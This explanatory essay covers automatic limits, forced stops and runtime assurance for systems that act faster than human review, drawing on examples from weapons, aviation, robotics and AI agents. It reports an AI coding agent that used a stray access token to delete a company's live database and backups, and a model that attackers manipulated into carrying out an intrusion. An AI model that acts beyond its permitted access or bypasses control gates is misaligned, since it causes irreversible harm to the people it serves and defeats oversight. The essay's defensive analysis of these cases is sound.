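# Automatic limits and forced stops for AI systems that act before people can review them

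## Why some AI systems must act before anyone can review them

Automatic limits and forced stops are safeguards that restrain an automated system without waiting for a human decision. Engineers build them for systems that have to act faster than a person can check, such as cars that brake for a pedestrian, weapons that intercept missiles, and software that cuts a hacked computer off from its network. People decide beforehand what the system may do and what will stop it, and a machine applies that decision later. The idea is older than modern AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that stock exchanges halt trading at preset levels because prices can move faster than people can reason.

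In April 2026 an AI coding agent, a program that plans and carries out programming tasks by itself, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said a single command deleted both, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own explanation. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token, a stored credential, gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service instructions. The API ran such commands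 immediately and offered no undo, although a person who clicked "delete" in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reconsider. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, which gives a reviewer time to stop a deletion before it does harm.

### The time budget

Engineers who design safety equipment for industrial plants have a name for the time available. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an industry association, takes the definition from the international standard IEC 61508: process safety time runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. Everything the safeguard does has to fit inside that period:

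*detection time + decision time + action time < time before harm*

Human review adds a term. Review latency is the time from a system's proposing or taking an action until a person has judged it and can intervene. If a person must approve the response, the condition becomes:

*detection time + decision time + review latency + action time < time before harm*

When the system's own action is the danger, as at PocketOS, the time is counted from that action and includes only review latency and the time a stop needs to take effect. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the term "speed mismatch" for a failure to meet the condition, meaning that harm occurs before the control system can react or, where a person is involved, before that person can understand and react.

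A robot arm that works without a cage may need to stop faster than a person can approve the stop. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* uses this case and notes that machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a scanner detects someone 2.4 metres from the edge of the arm's reach, so that person could be in danger 1.5 seconds later. If the scanner needs 0.1 seconds, the controller 0.02 and the brakes 0.4, the arm stops after 0.52 seconds. If a supervisor at a screen also needs five seconds to look, understand and approve the stop, the arm stops after 5.52 seconds, in which time the person could have walked almost nine metres.

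Engineers usually want a safety margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, and treats it as a judgement about how cautious to be. The robot also meets this stricter limit, responding in 0.52 seconds when the limit is 0.75, and the spare time matters because brakes wear. Plant engineers apply the process safety time to people too. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an operator's response to an alarm counts as a layer of protection only if the operator can complete it within that time, the alarm is clear, and the steps are written down.

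The time before harm varies enormously between fields. In a power grid, a hacked substation could set off cascading failures within milliseconds, while human escalation procedures take minutes to hours, according to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026). Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received computer warnings of a nuclear attack and correctly judged them to be a malfunction, had 30 minutes, according to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Leins and Kaspersen, 2021).

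| Situation | Time before harm | Can a person review the response first? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a hacked substation in a power grid | Milliseconds | No |
| Braking for a pedestrian | About a second | No |
| Cutting an intruder off from a computer network | Minutes | Only if someone is already watching |
| Judging a missile warning in 1983 | 30 minutes | Yes, and Petrov did |

An AI system's speed rules out human review only when the harm also comes fast, or when the system makes too many decisions for reviewers to keep up. Leins and Kaspersen compare Petrov's half hour with the milliseconds in which automated systems now make decisions, but this confuses the time available before harm occurs with the time a machine takes to decide. A faster computer does not shorten a missile's flight, and if the harm is half an hour away, a machine that decides in a millisecond can still wait that long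 for a person to review its decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives fairly exact meanings to three phrases common in discussions of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role, regardless of their technical sophistication. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, it selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The same scheme fits a coding agent. A person in the loop approves each command before it runs, a person on the loop watches the commands run and can interrupt, and a person out of the loop reads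 the log afterwards, if at all.

When a person is in the loop, the action cannot start until the full review latency has passed. When a person is on the loop, the action starts immediately, and the person must notice any problem and stop the action before the harm is done. This works when harm builds up gradually but fails when one command does all the damage. When people are out of the loop, review latency is not a factor.

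Before its 2023 update, the Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in local defence of manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but never to select people as targets. When time was short, the directive required less of the operator and instead limited where the weapons could be used and what they could target.

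The labels describe how people choose to run a machine as much as what it can do. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision on each engagement. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, argues for dropping the loop terms entirely because they falsely imply continuous human oversight, which it says even conventional weapons lack.

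That complaint applies well beyond weapons, because a person can be in the loop and contribute very little. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target. Twenty seconds is much longer than a car has to brake, but a reviewer needs more than time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, and says that approval becomes largely formal without them.

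A high volume of actions can also make prior review impractical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest kind and the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. If an agent issued a thousand commands an hour and each took thirty seconds to check, reviewing them all would require more than eight people working without a break.

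When a person supervises a system instead of approving each action, actions no longer queue for approval, but the supervisor gets bored. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note from decades of research on automation that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring. A reliable system makes this worse. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how supervisors' attention drifts and how automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even against contrary evidence, leads them to give up independent judgement. The supervisor of a system that almost never fails is therefore probably the least prepared to handle a failure. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to do so. They also concede that real-time oversight, the main subject of their framework, may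 be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents.

### Deciding in advance

When nobody can review an action in time, someone has to judge it in advance. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards tend to conflate. People or mechanisms exercise *control* before or during operation to prevent failures. Examples include programmed constraints and a person who approves each action. *Oversight* happens mostly afterwards, or at the level of policy, through audits, log reviews, liability and appeals. It finds and repairs failures and gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Some oversight comes early, such as attacking a system in tests before release to find its weaknesses, but it prevents harm only if someone then applies a control.

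Other writers distinguish oversight from control differently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses "anticipatory oversight" for setting permissible actions before a system runs, which Manheim and Homewood would classify as control. Under either definition, an auditor who read Railway's logs the next morning could have explained the deletion and recommended narrower tokens, but could not have stopped it.

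Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either a person judging in real time or a prior definition of what the system may do. Without that person, control depends entirely on the definition. Designers then need, they argue, a formal description of all the relevant systems and of every scenario in which the limits must apply. Engineers routinely manage this for a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, because the pump does one job under conditions they know. This meets the requirements of control theory, which are a known system and enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design such controls where the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action.

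An AI agent with an open-ended task is much closer to the second case than to the fuel pump. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with two familiar tools. A kill switch, which ends all of a system's activity at once, helps against a triggering event only if someone has anticipated and specified that event. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to.

This is a serious objection to relying on preset limits alone, but it does not make partial limits worthless. Railway's 48-hour delay guards against an agent deleting a database, whatever the cause, though it does not cover other kinds of damage. Manheim and Homewood's demand for completeness applies to the claim that preset limits are enough.

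Deciding in advance also shifts authority from the people who respond to an incident to the people who approve the system's design. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which opens when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures can work. Existing rules mostly assume that a person observes an incident, weighs the options and authorises a response. In a fast system, people approve the design and its constraints, and the system later acts within them. If the system cuts off part of a network, a regulator may find that nobody made that decision at the time and that responsibility is spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners. Investigators then have to reconstruct the decision from logs.

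The engineers who designed the fuel pump's controller held the same kind of authority, because whoever sets the threshold for even the simplest automatic stop has made the decision, perhaps years before it takes effect. Yazdinejad and colleagues see the software's discretion as the new element. With a fixed playbook, the designer has already chosen the response to each event. With what they call agentic defence, the designer has chosen only a set of permitted responses, and the software picks among them according to context. They acknowledge that fully agentic defence remains largely conceptual and that most deployed systems operate under tight constraints, so their argument is more a forecast about governance than a finding from incidents.

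### The parts of an automatic safeguard

The robot arm illustrates parts that recur in cars, markets and computer networks. The *primary system* is the one whose actions need limiting, here the software that plans and drives the arm's movements. *Bounds* are limits that people fix before operation, such as a top speed or a region the arm may not enter. The arm's *safety envelope* is the set of states and actions within which it may operate freely. A separate *monitor*, here the scanner and a small program attached to it, checks where people are. The monitor's *trigger* is the condition for intervening, here a person within 2.4 metres.

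When the trigger fires, control passes to a *backup controller*, a much simpler program that engineers can trust because it only brings the arm to rest. This automatic stop, which needs no human decision at the time, is a *forced halt*. The arm then stands still with its brakes on, which is its *fallback state*. It moves again only after a *reset*, and the designers must decide who may perform one. They might require a worker to check the area and press a button, or let the arm restart by itself once the scanner detects nobody.

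Such a safeguard can go wrong in two ways. A *false activation* is an intervention when there is no danger, such as when the arm stops because the scanner mistook a swinging door for a person. A *missed activation* occurs when the arm fails to stop for a real person, or stops too late. This can happen even when every component works as designed. Suppose the factory shortens the trigger distance to 0.8 metres to reduce interruptions. The person now reaches the arm in 0.5 seconds, but the arm needs 0.52 seconds to stop, so it is still moving when the person arrives. A trigger distance of six metres would avoid that, but it would stop production whenever somebody walked past.

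Better evidence reduces both errors but takes time to collect. The scanner could rule out most swinging doors by taking several readings before it fired, but each extra reading would use up part of the same second and a half.

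## Limits fixed in advance on what a system may do

A bound can avoid that delay because it checks the action without having to assess the danger. An arm limited to half a metre per second stays within that speed whether or not the scanner has detected anyone. The factory loses speed as a result, since the arm moves just as slowly when the room is empty.

### What a bound covers and what enforces it

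A limit can restrict what a system acts on, where it acts, how large each action is, how many times it may act and for how long. The access token that the PocketOS agent found had almost none of these limits. Its issuer could have restricted it to test databases on one project's servers, capped it at a hundred records per deletion and ten deletions in all, and made it expire after an hour.

A limit on one aspect of a system's operation can protect another. For example, a shorter time limit gives the description of a target less time to go out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the description that was accurate at launch no longer is. The Pentagon's rules leave it unclear whether the drones may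 now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

An instruction such as "never delete live data" is a weak bound if only the primary system applies it, because that system may misread it or find a reason to ignore it. Engineers get a firmer limit by placing a gate between the system and whatever carries out its actions. The system proposes an action, and the gate puts the proposal into a standard form, compares it with the rules and either passes it on or refuses it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, expresses the gate's decision *d* as a function:

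*d = B(A, P, S)*

Here *A* is the proposed action in its standard form, *P* is the policy and *S* is the current state of affairs. The formula does not include the agent's reasoning, so an agent cannot get an action through the gate by arguing for it. For the same reason, the gate can stop an agent from carrying out a bad plan but not from forming one. The paper also proves that such a check always takes some time, which counts against the time budget. The gate gives no protection if the agent can bypass it, as at PocketOS, where the agent's stray token was a second route to the database.

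### Single actions and running totals

Let *aᵢ* be the size of a system's *i*-th action. A *per-action limit* caps each one separately:

*aᵢ ≤ m* for every *i*

A *cumulative limit* caps their sum:

*a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ M*

If the only limit is a cap of *m* per action, *n* actions can add up to *n × m*, and the total is unbounded unless *n* is also limited. An agent that may delete a hundred records per command can delete 100,000 with a thousand commands without breaking the limit. A cumulative limit prevents this, but the gate must then keep a running total, and the designers must decide what resets it to zero. With a cap per unit of time, the total resets when a new period begins.

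The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was ordinary flight-control software rather than AI, had a limit on each activation but no effective limit on their combined effect. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee wrote in its 2019 final report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610 that one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. Boeing had raised that limit from 0.6 degrees during development. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement took a little over nine seconds.

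Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high nose five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could activate again, with a fresh allowance of 2.5 degrees. The pilots' correction therefore also acted as the reset. If *cᵢ* is the pilots' correction after the *i*-th activation, the stabiliser's net movement after *n* full activations is:

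*(2.5 − c₁) + (2.5 − c₂) + … + (2.5 − cₙ)* degrees

If each activation adds 2.5 degrees and the crew reverses only two, half a degree remains every time. After five rounds, that adds up to 2.5 degrees, the same as one activation with no correction.

On 29 October 2018, one of flight 610's two sensors read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel them. All 189 people on board died. A false reading activated MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would recognise a false activation and respond correctly, and had not tested how they would cope with the other alarms a failed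 sensor sets off.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in 2020, it required three changes to MCAS. The software now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. This last requirement limits the total movement, whereas the old limit of 2.5 degrees applied only to a single movement.

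### Where a safe limit comes from

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes three ways to set a safety envelope for machine learning systems that act too fast for human review. The three methods differ in how much the designers need to know.

If designers fully understand how the system and its surroundings behave, they can build a *provable* envelope, a set of limits proven to prevent a particular accident. The standard example is a car that always keeps enough distance to stop, however hard the car in front brakes. The driving software can then be completely opaque, because nothing it does inside the envelope can cause the collision that the proof rules out.

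A *heuristic* envelope is a set of limits chosen without a model of the system they apply to. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices reach preset levels, regardless of why prices moved. Such an envelope is easier to build than one based on a model but guarantees much less, since traders can manipulate a market while its prices stay within those levels.

Manheim's own proposal is a *dynamic* envelope. The primary system acts at full speed within its current limits, automated tools monitor its circumstances for changes, and people revise the limits at their own pace. Because people no longer review individual actions, the delay in human review matters only when the circumstances change.

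The paper's example is software that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from the accounts it catches. An attacker sets up bots that post real propaganda, which the software correctly flags. But the attacker has worded the posts so that learning from them distorts what the software treats as propaganda. After enough of these posts, the software begins to ban innocent accounts that the attacker has chosen.

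Manheim would add a monitor that uses change-point detection, a statistical method for finding when the pattern in a stream of data changes. Suppose nine in ten flagged posts normally contain a link, and overnight the share falls to four in ten. The shift alone doesn't show whether this is an attack, but the monitor can make the software stop and wait for review. Alternatively, the bans can continue while the monitor keeps the new posts out of the training data until someone has looked at them. This gives reviewers time to compare the change with other sources. If other networks report the same shift, bots have probably changed their behavior everywhere, and the software should learn from it. If nobody else has seen it, an attack is more likely. The software can also have a fixed rule, such as never suspending certain kinds of account without a person's approval.

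If a shift in the data stops all bans, an attacker can change the bots' style on purpose, switch the defence off and post freely until the reviewers finish. Keeping the new posts out of the training data instead avoids this, but the software may then miss bots that really have changed. An attacker who changes the posts slowly enough may escape the monitor. Manheim calls the approach a stop-gap and in 2018 knew of no system that used it. It can work only where circumstances change more slowly than people can revise the limits.

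### Weapons that defend against sudden attack

Navies have used a simple form of adjustable envelope for decades. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles at close range. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI. Operators define a target profile by setting minimum and maximum values for properties such as speed and angle of approach. Once the crew activates the gun, it finds, tracks and fires at whatever matches the profile. People supervise the gun as it works and can physically disable it if it stops responding to commands. The profile limits what the gun can target, but the gun also destroys friendly objects that match it.

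*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the engagement or ask the operator for further input before continuing. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version limited only the time, not the area. The revision also softened the standard of proof, as the previous version said testing should "ensure" that weapons met its requirements.

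The directive contains no figures for time or distance, so the commander has to supply them. Its limits also apply to each engagement separately. A weapon that finishes one attack on time and inside its area may begin another, much as MCAS could activate repeatedly, unless the commander adds a limit across all engagements. The directive allows such a limit under "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" but does not require one.

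Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only equipment. The 2023 text extended this exemption to weapons stationed away from the base they protect and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people as targets, but they need the senior approvals, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive in cases of urgent military need.

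These rules may soon change, if they have not already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, and it classifies what its radar detects by comparing it with stored criteria. In March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado jet returning to base. In findings published in 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world,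 and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

The Patriot's crew decided to fire. They had about a minute and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

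The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched few missile attacks. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed one battery once and the criteria had wrongly matched only one friendly aircraft in 10,000, the batteries would have identified about four friendly aircraft as targets, along with the nine missiles.

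More review time might have saved the Tornado, and so might a better bound. Before the war, people could have taken weeks to narrow the criteria to the missiles Iraq was thought to have. Under Manheim's dynamic envelope, people would do this kind of work, because it takes expert judgement and doesn't have to be finished within a minute.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva but failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states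 did agree to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the states left open whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

They disagree much less about what to limit. In 2023 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report saying that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed stricter, legally binding limits on the same things. Its proposal would also prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and would allow the rest only where there are no civilians.

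| | Department of Defense directive, 2023 | Governmental experts, 2023 | Red Cross proposal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Equipment only, unless senior officials approve otherwise | Limit the types when necessary | Never people, and only objects that are military by nature |
| Time and area | As the commander and operator intend | Limit both when necessary | Limit both, so that people can judge each attack |
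| Total scale | Not mentioned | Limit when necessary | Limit |
| Status | Internal US policy | Not binding | Proposed as binding law |

None of the three gives a number of minutes or square kilometres. That is reasonable, because an area limit that is safe at sea may be reckless over a city. But a state could then accept every limit in the table and still set each one too wide to restrain anything.

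### When permission does not arrive in time

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that the Pentagon's policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. Oktenli finds three gaps. A fast system can finish an action before its supervisor can intervene, in which case the action was "in practice, taken without authority". A series of harmless steps can also add up to serious harm, which cannot be detected by checking each step separately. And an adversary can persuade a system to abandon its own restraint. In a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations.

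A commander who has fixed a system's targets, area and duration has authorised the actions that fall within those limits, even if nobody reviews each one. The exception is an action that the limits allow but the commander never considered.

To counter persuasion, Oktenli recommends a gate outside the model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model does not control. Somebody still has to own that gate, and the White House memorandum directs the national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. For actions that happen too fast for people to review, Oktenli proposes that the system wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if nobody authorises it in that time.

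The essay proposes handling accumulating steps by giving the system less freedom as the stakes rise. The system might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but it would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. This works when the last step in a series is visibly dangerous, because the approval requirement stops that step. It does little when each step involves something unimportant and the harm comes from the combination. A running total would not help much in that case either, because actions such as moving, scanning and opening a file cannot be added up. The designers would need rules about sequences, such as barring a system that has read confidential files from then sending messages outside the organisation, and they would have to anticipate each dangerous sequence.

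Software designers have a similar rule for safety checks that don't finish in time. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), the gate blocks a high-risk action if the check misses its deadline, but may let a lower-risk one proceed if it logs the action and alerts someone. Both schemes assume that waiting is safer when the stakes are high, which is usually true for a strike on a building or the deletion of a database.

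In missile defence, aborting an engagement can be unsafe. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second towards a ship whose radar first detects it nine kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds before it hits. If the system waits 25 seconds for permission before aborting, only five seconds remain. The gun needs ten to engage the missile, so the missile hits the ship. The Department of Defense directive addresses this problem in its definition of failure, which states that minimising failures does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets.

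Whether the default should be to fire or to hold depends on how likely a mistake is and on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an object matching the profile is friendly, *F* the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and *M* the harm from letting a missile through. If no permission arrives, firing does less harm on average when:

*(1 − p) × M > p × F*

In the Patriot example, four of the thirteen objects that matched the profile were friendly, so *p* is about 0.31 over the whole campaign. At that rate, firing is the better default even if a missile would kill no more people than a mistaken shot. But on a day when Iraq launched nothing and hundreds of coalition aircraft were flying, anything that matched was almost certainly friendly, so the better default was to hold fire.

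No single default is right both during an attack and at other times, so someone has to change it as conditions change. A commander can authorise automatic fire in advance against one kind of target in one area while an attack is under way, and have the weapon hold its fire otherwise. If the authorisation lasts ten minutes, the ship can defend itself against a missile during that time, and a friendly pilot who happens to match the target profile is in danger for no longer than that.

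## Backup controllers and what can be proved about them

A ten-minute authorisation limits how long a weapon can keep making a mistake, but correcting the mistake requires a backup controller. The standard design for adding one is the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers prove that a machine stays safe without proving anything about the AI that normally runs it.

The alternative is to test the AI, which takes a very long time when the failures that matter are rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, its makers would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to its driving software. A Simplex proof still holds after such changes because it does not depend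 on how the primary system works.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The student drives until the instructor has to step in. An instructor who grabs the wheel just before a crash is too late, so the system has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still help.

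*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safety envelope must therefore contain only *recoverable* states, those from which the backup controller can still avoid an accident.

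Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, calculate the envelope for a simulated rover that drives among obstacles. A neural network steers it towards a target, and the backup starts by braking as hard as it can. From speed *v*, with a maximum deceleration of *a*, the rover needs this distance to stop:

*v² / 2a*

The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its brakes can slow it at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The designers add a clearance of 0.2 metres, and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the rover is in a recoverable state only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

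Ten times a second, the safeguard runs through the same steps:

1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the rover a tenth of a second later.
3. If the rover could still stop in time from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the monitor discards the command and the backup brakes.

Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle at top speed and the network proposes to keep going. At 0.50 metres the monitor allows it, because the next step ends at 0.42. At 0.42 metres the next step would end at 0.34, so the backup takes over and the rover stops 0.22 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that checked only the current position would have allowed that step, and the rover would have stopped at 0.14 metres, inside its required clearance.

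### Why the guarantee holds, and when it doesn't

Let *R* be the set of recoverable states. The designers have to show that no state in *R* is an accident, and that if the backup controls the machine for one period starting in *R*, the machine is still in *R* at the end. The second condition holds for the rover because every centimetre it travels while braking shortens its remaining stopping distance by a centimetre.

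The proof is by induction over decision periods. The machine starts in *R*. Suppose it is in *R* at the beginning of some period. If the monitor accepts the proposed command, it has already calculated that the next state is in *R*. If it rejects the command, the backup acts, which keeps the machine in *R* by the second fact. Either way, the machine begins the next period in *R*, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. The proof holds for any proposed command, even a random or malicious one, provided the primary system cannot bypass the monitor.

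NASA researchers have checked a general version of this argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, requires engineers applying the result to a particular drone to show that it starts in a safe state, that the monitor catches any departure while a handover still works, and that the backup keeps the drone safe from there. The framework also allows for time between checks. In one example, a drone must follow another without getting too close. The proof required the interval between checks to be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest, a condition the researchers found only while attempting the proof.

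The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in an ordinary way.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the rover |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the next state correctly | Worn brakes manage only 0.8 m/s², so stopping takes 0.4 metres |
| The sensors report the true state | A sensor misses a pane of glass |
| Disturbances stay within a known limit | The floor slopes more steeply than the designers allowed for |
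| The backup works from every state in which it takes over | Hard braking on a bend tips the rover over |

Designers can allow for some error by having the monitor calculate not just one next state but every state that could follow a command, given the largest disturbance they expect. The monitor accepts the command only if all of those states are recoverable. This makes the envelope smaller, so the backup takes over more often. Setting the threshold is harder when the sensors are uncertain, as emergency braking in cars illustrates.

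Musau and colleagues tested a system that did not meet the fourth assumption. Learned controllers steered a one-tenth-scale racing car around a track. The monitor calculated every position the car could reach within a second if it held its current command. If any of them overlapped a wall or a traffic cone, it handed control to a backup program that steers towards gaps. The calculation came with a proof, but the backup did not. In 1,440 simulated runs the car crashed 93 times. More than half of these crashes happened at the highest speed with networks that had learned by imitating another controller, and the researchers later eliminated those by making the monitor look further ahead. They say that ruling out every collision would also require a verified backup and verified switching logic.

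The real car did not crash in any of its 80 runs, but this is mostly evidence about the backup controller. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the monitor kept detecting possible collisions with the walls, and the learned controllers drove only about 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up.

Backup controllers that are each proved safe against a different hazard can also conflict. An aircraft may have to leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground, and its two backups then command different manoeuvres. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes delivery robots with three monitors, which the designers ranked with collisions first, the edge of the permitted area second and the battery third. While a robot is following the collision monitor, the guarantees from the other two do not hold.

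### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, a primary system that had triggered the backup stayed disabled until a person switched it on again. This is cautious, but a rover that waited for a person after every obstacle would rarely reach its target. If the primary system instead regains control as soon as the state allows, it may propose the same bad command again, and control can then switch between the two controllers many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out the machinery and jolt passengers.

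Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The network regains control of their rover only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which the backup would take over if the rover were at top speed. In the model car, the learned controller must propose safe commands for 1.25 seconds in a row before it can drive again.

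Neural Simplex also uses the interruption to improve the network. While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and a training program penalises the unrecoverable ones. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then ran the old and new networks without a backup from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training improved the network less. The eight remaining failures are a reason to keep the backup. The obstacles also stood in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may be familiarity with that course.

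A safeguard used during training can also prevent training from correcting a network's faults. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an upright pole. In one version, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement as if the network had chosen it. In later tests, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for such commands during training proposed none. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favors retraining an already trained network on the backup's commands, because that requires no simulation and so uses fewer resources.

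Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas shows why the time of handover matters. A network sets the insulin dose for a diabetic patient, and the backup can only switch the pump off. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor must block a dose that would become dangerous much later. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network at first, and it gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but it gave none after retraining.

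### Checking a plan instead of a controller

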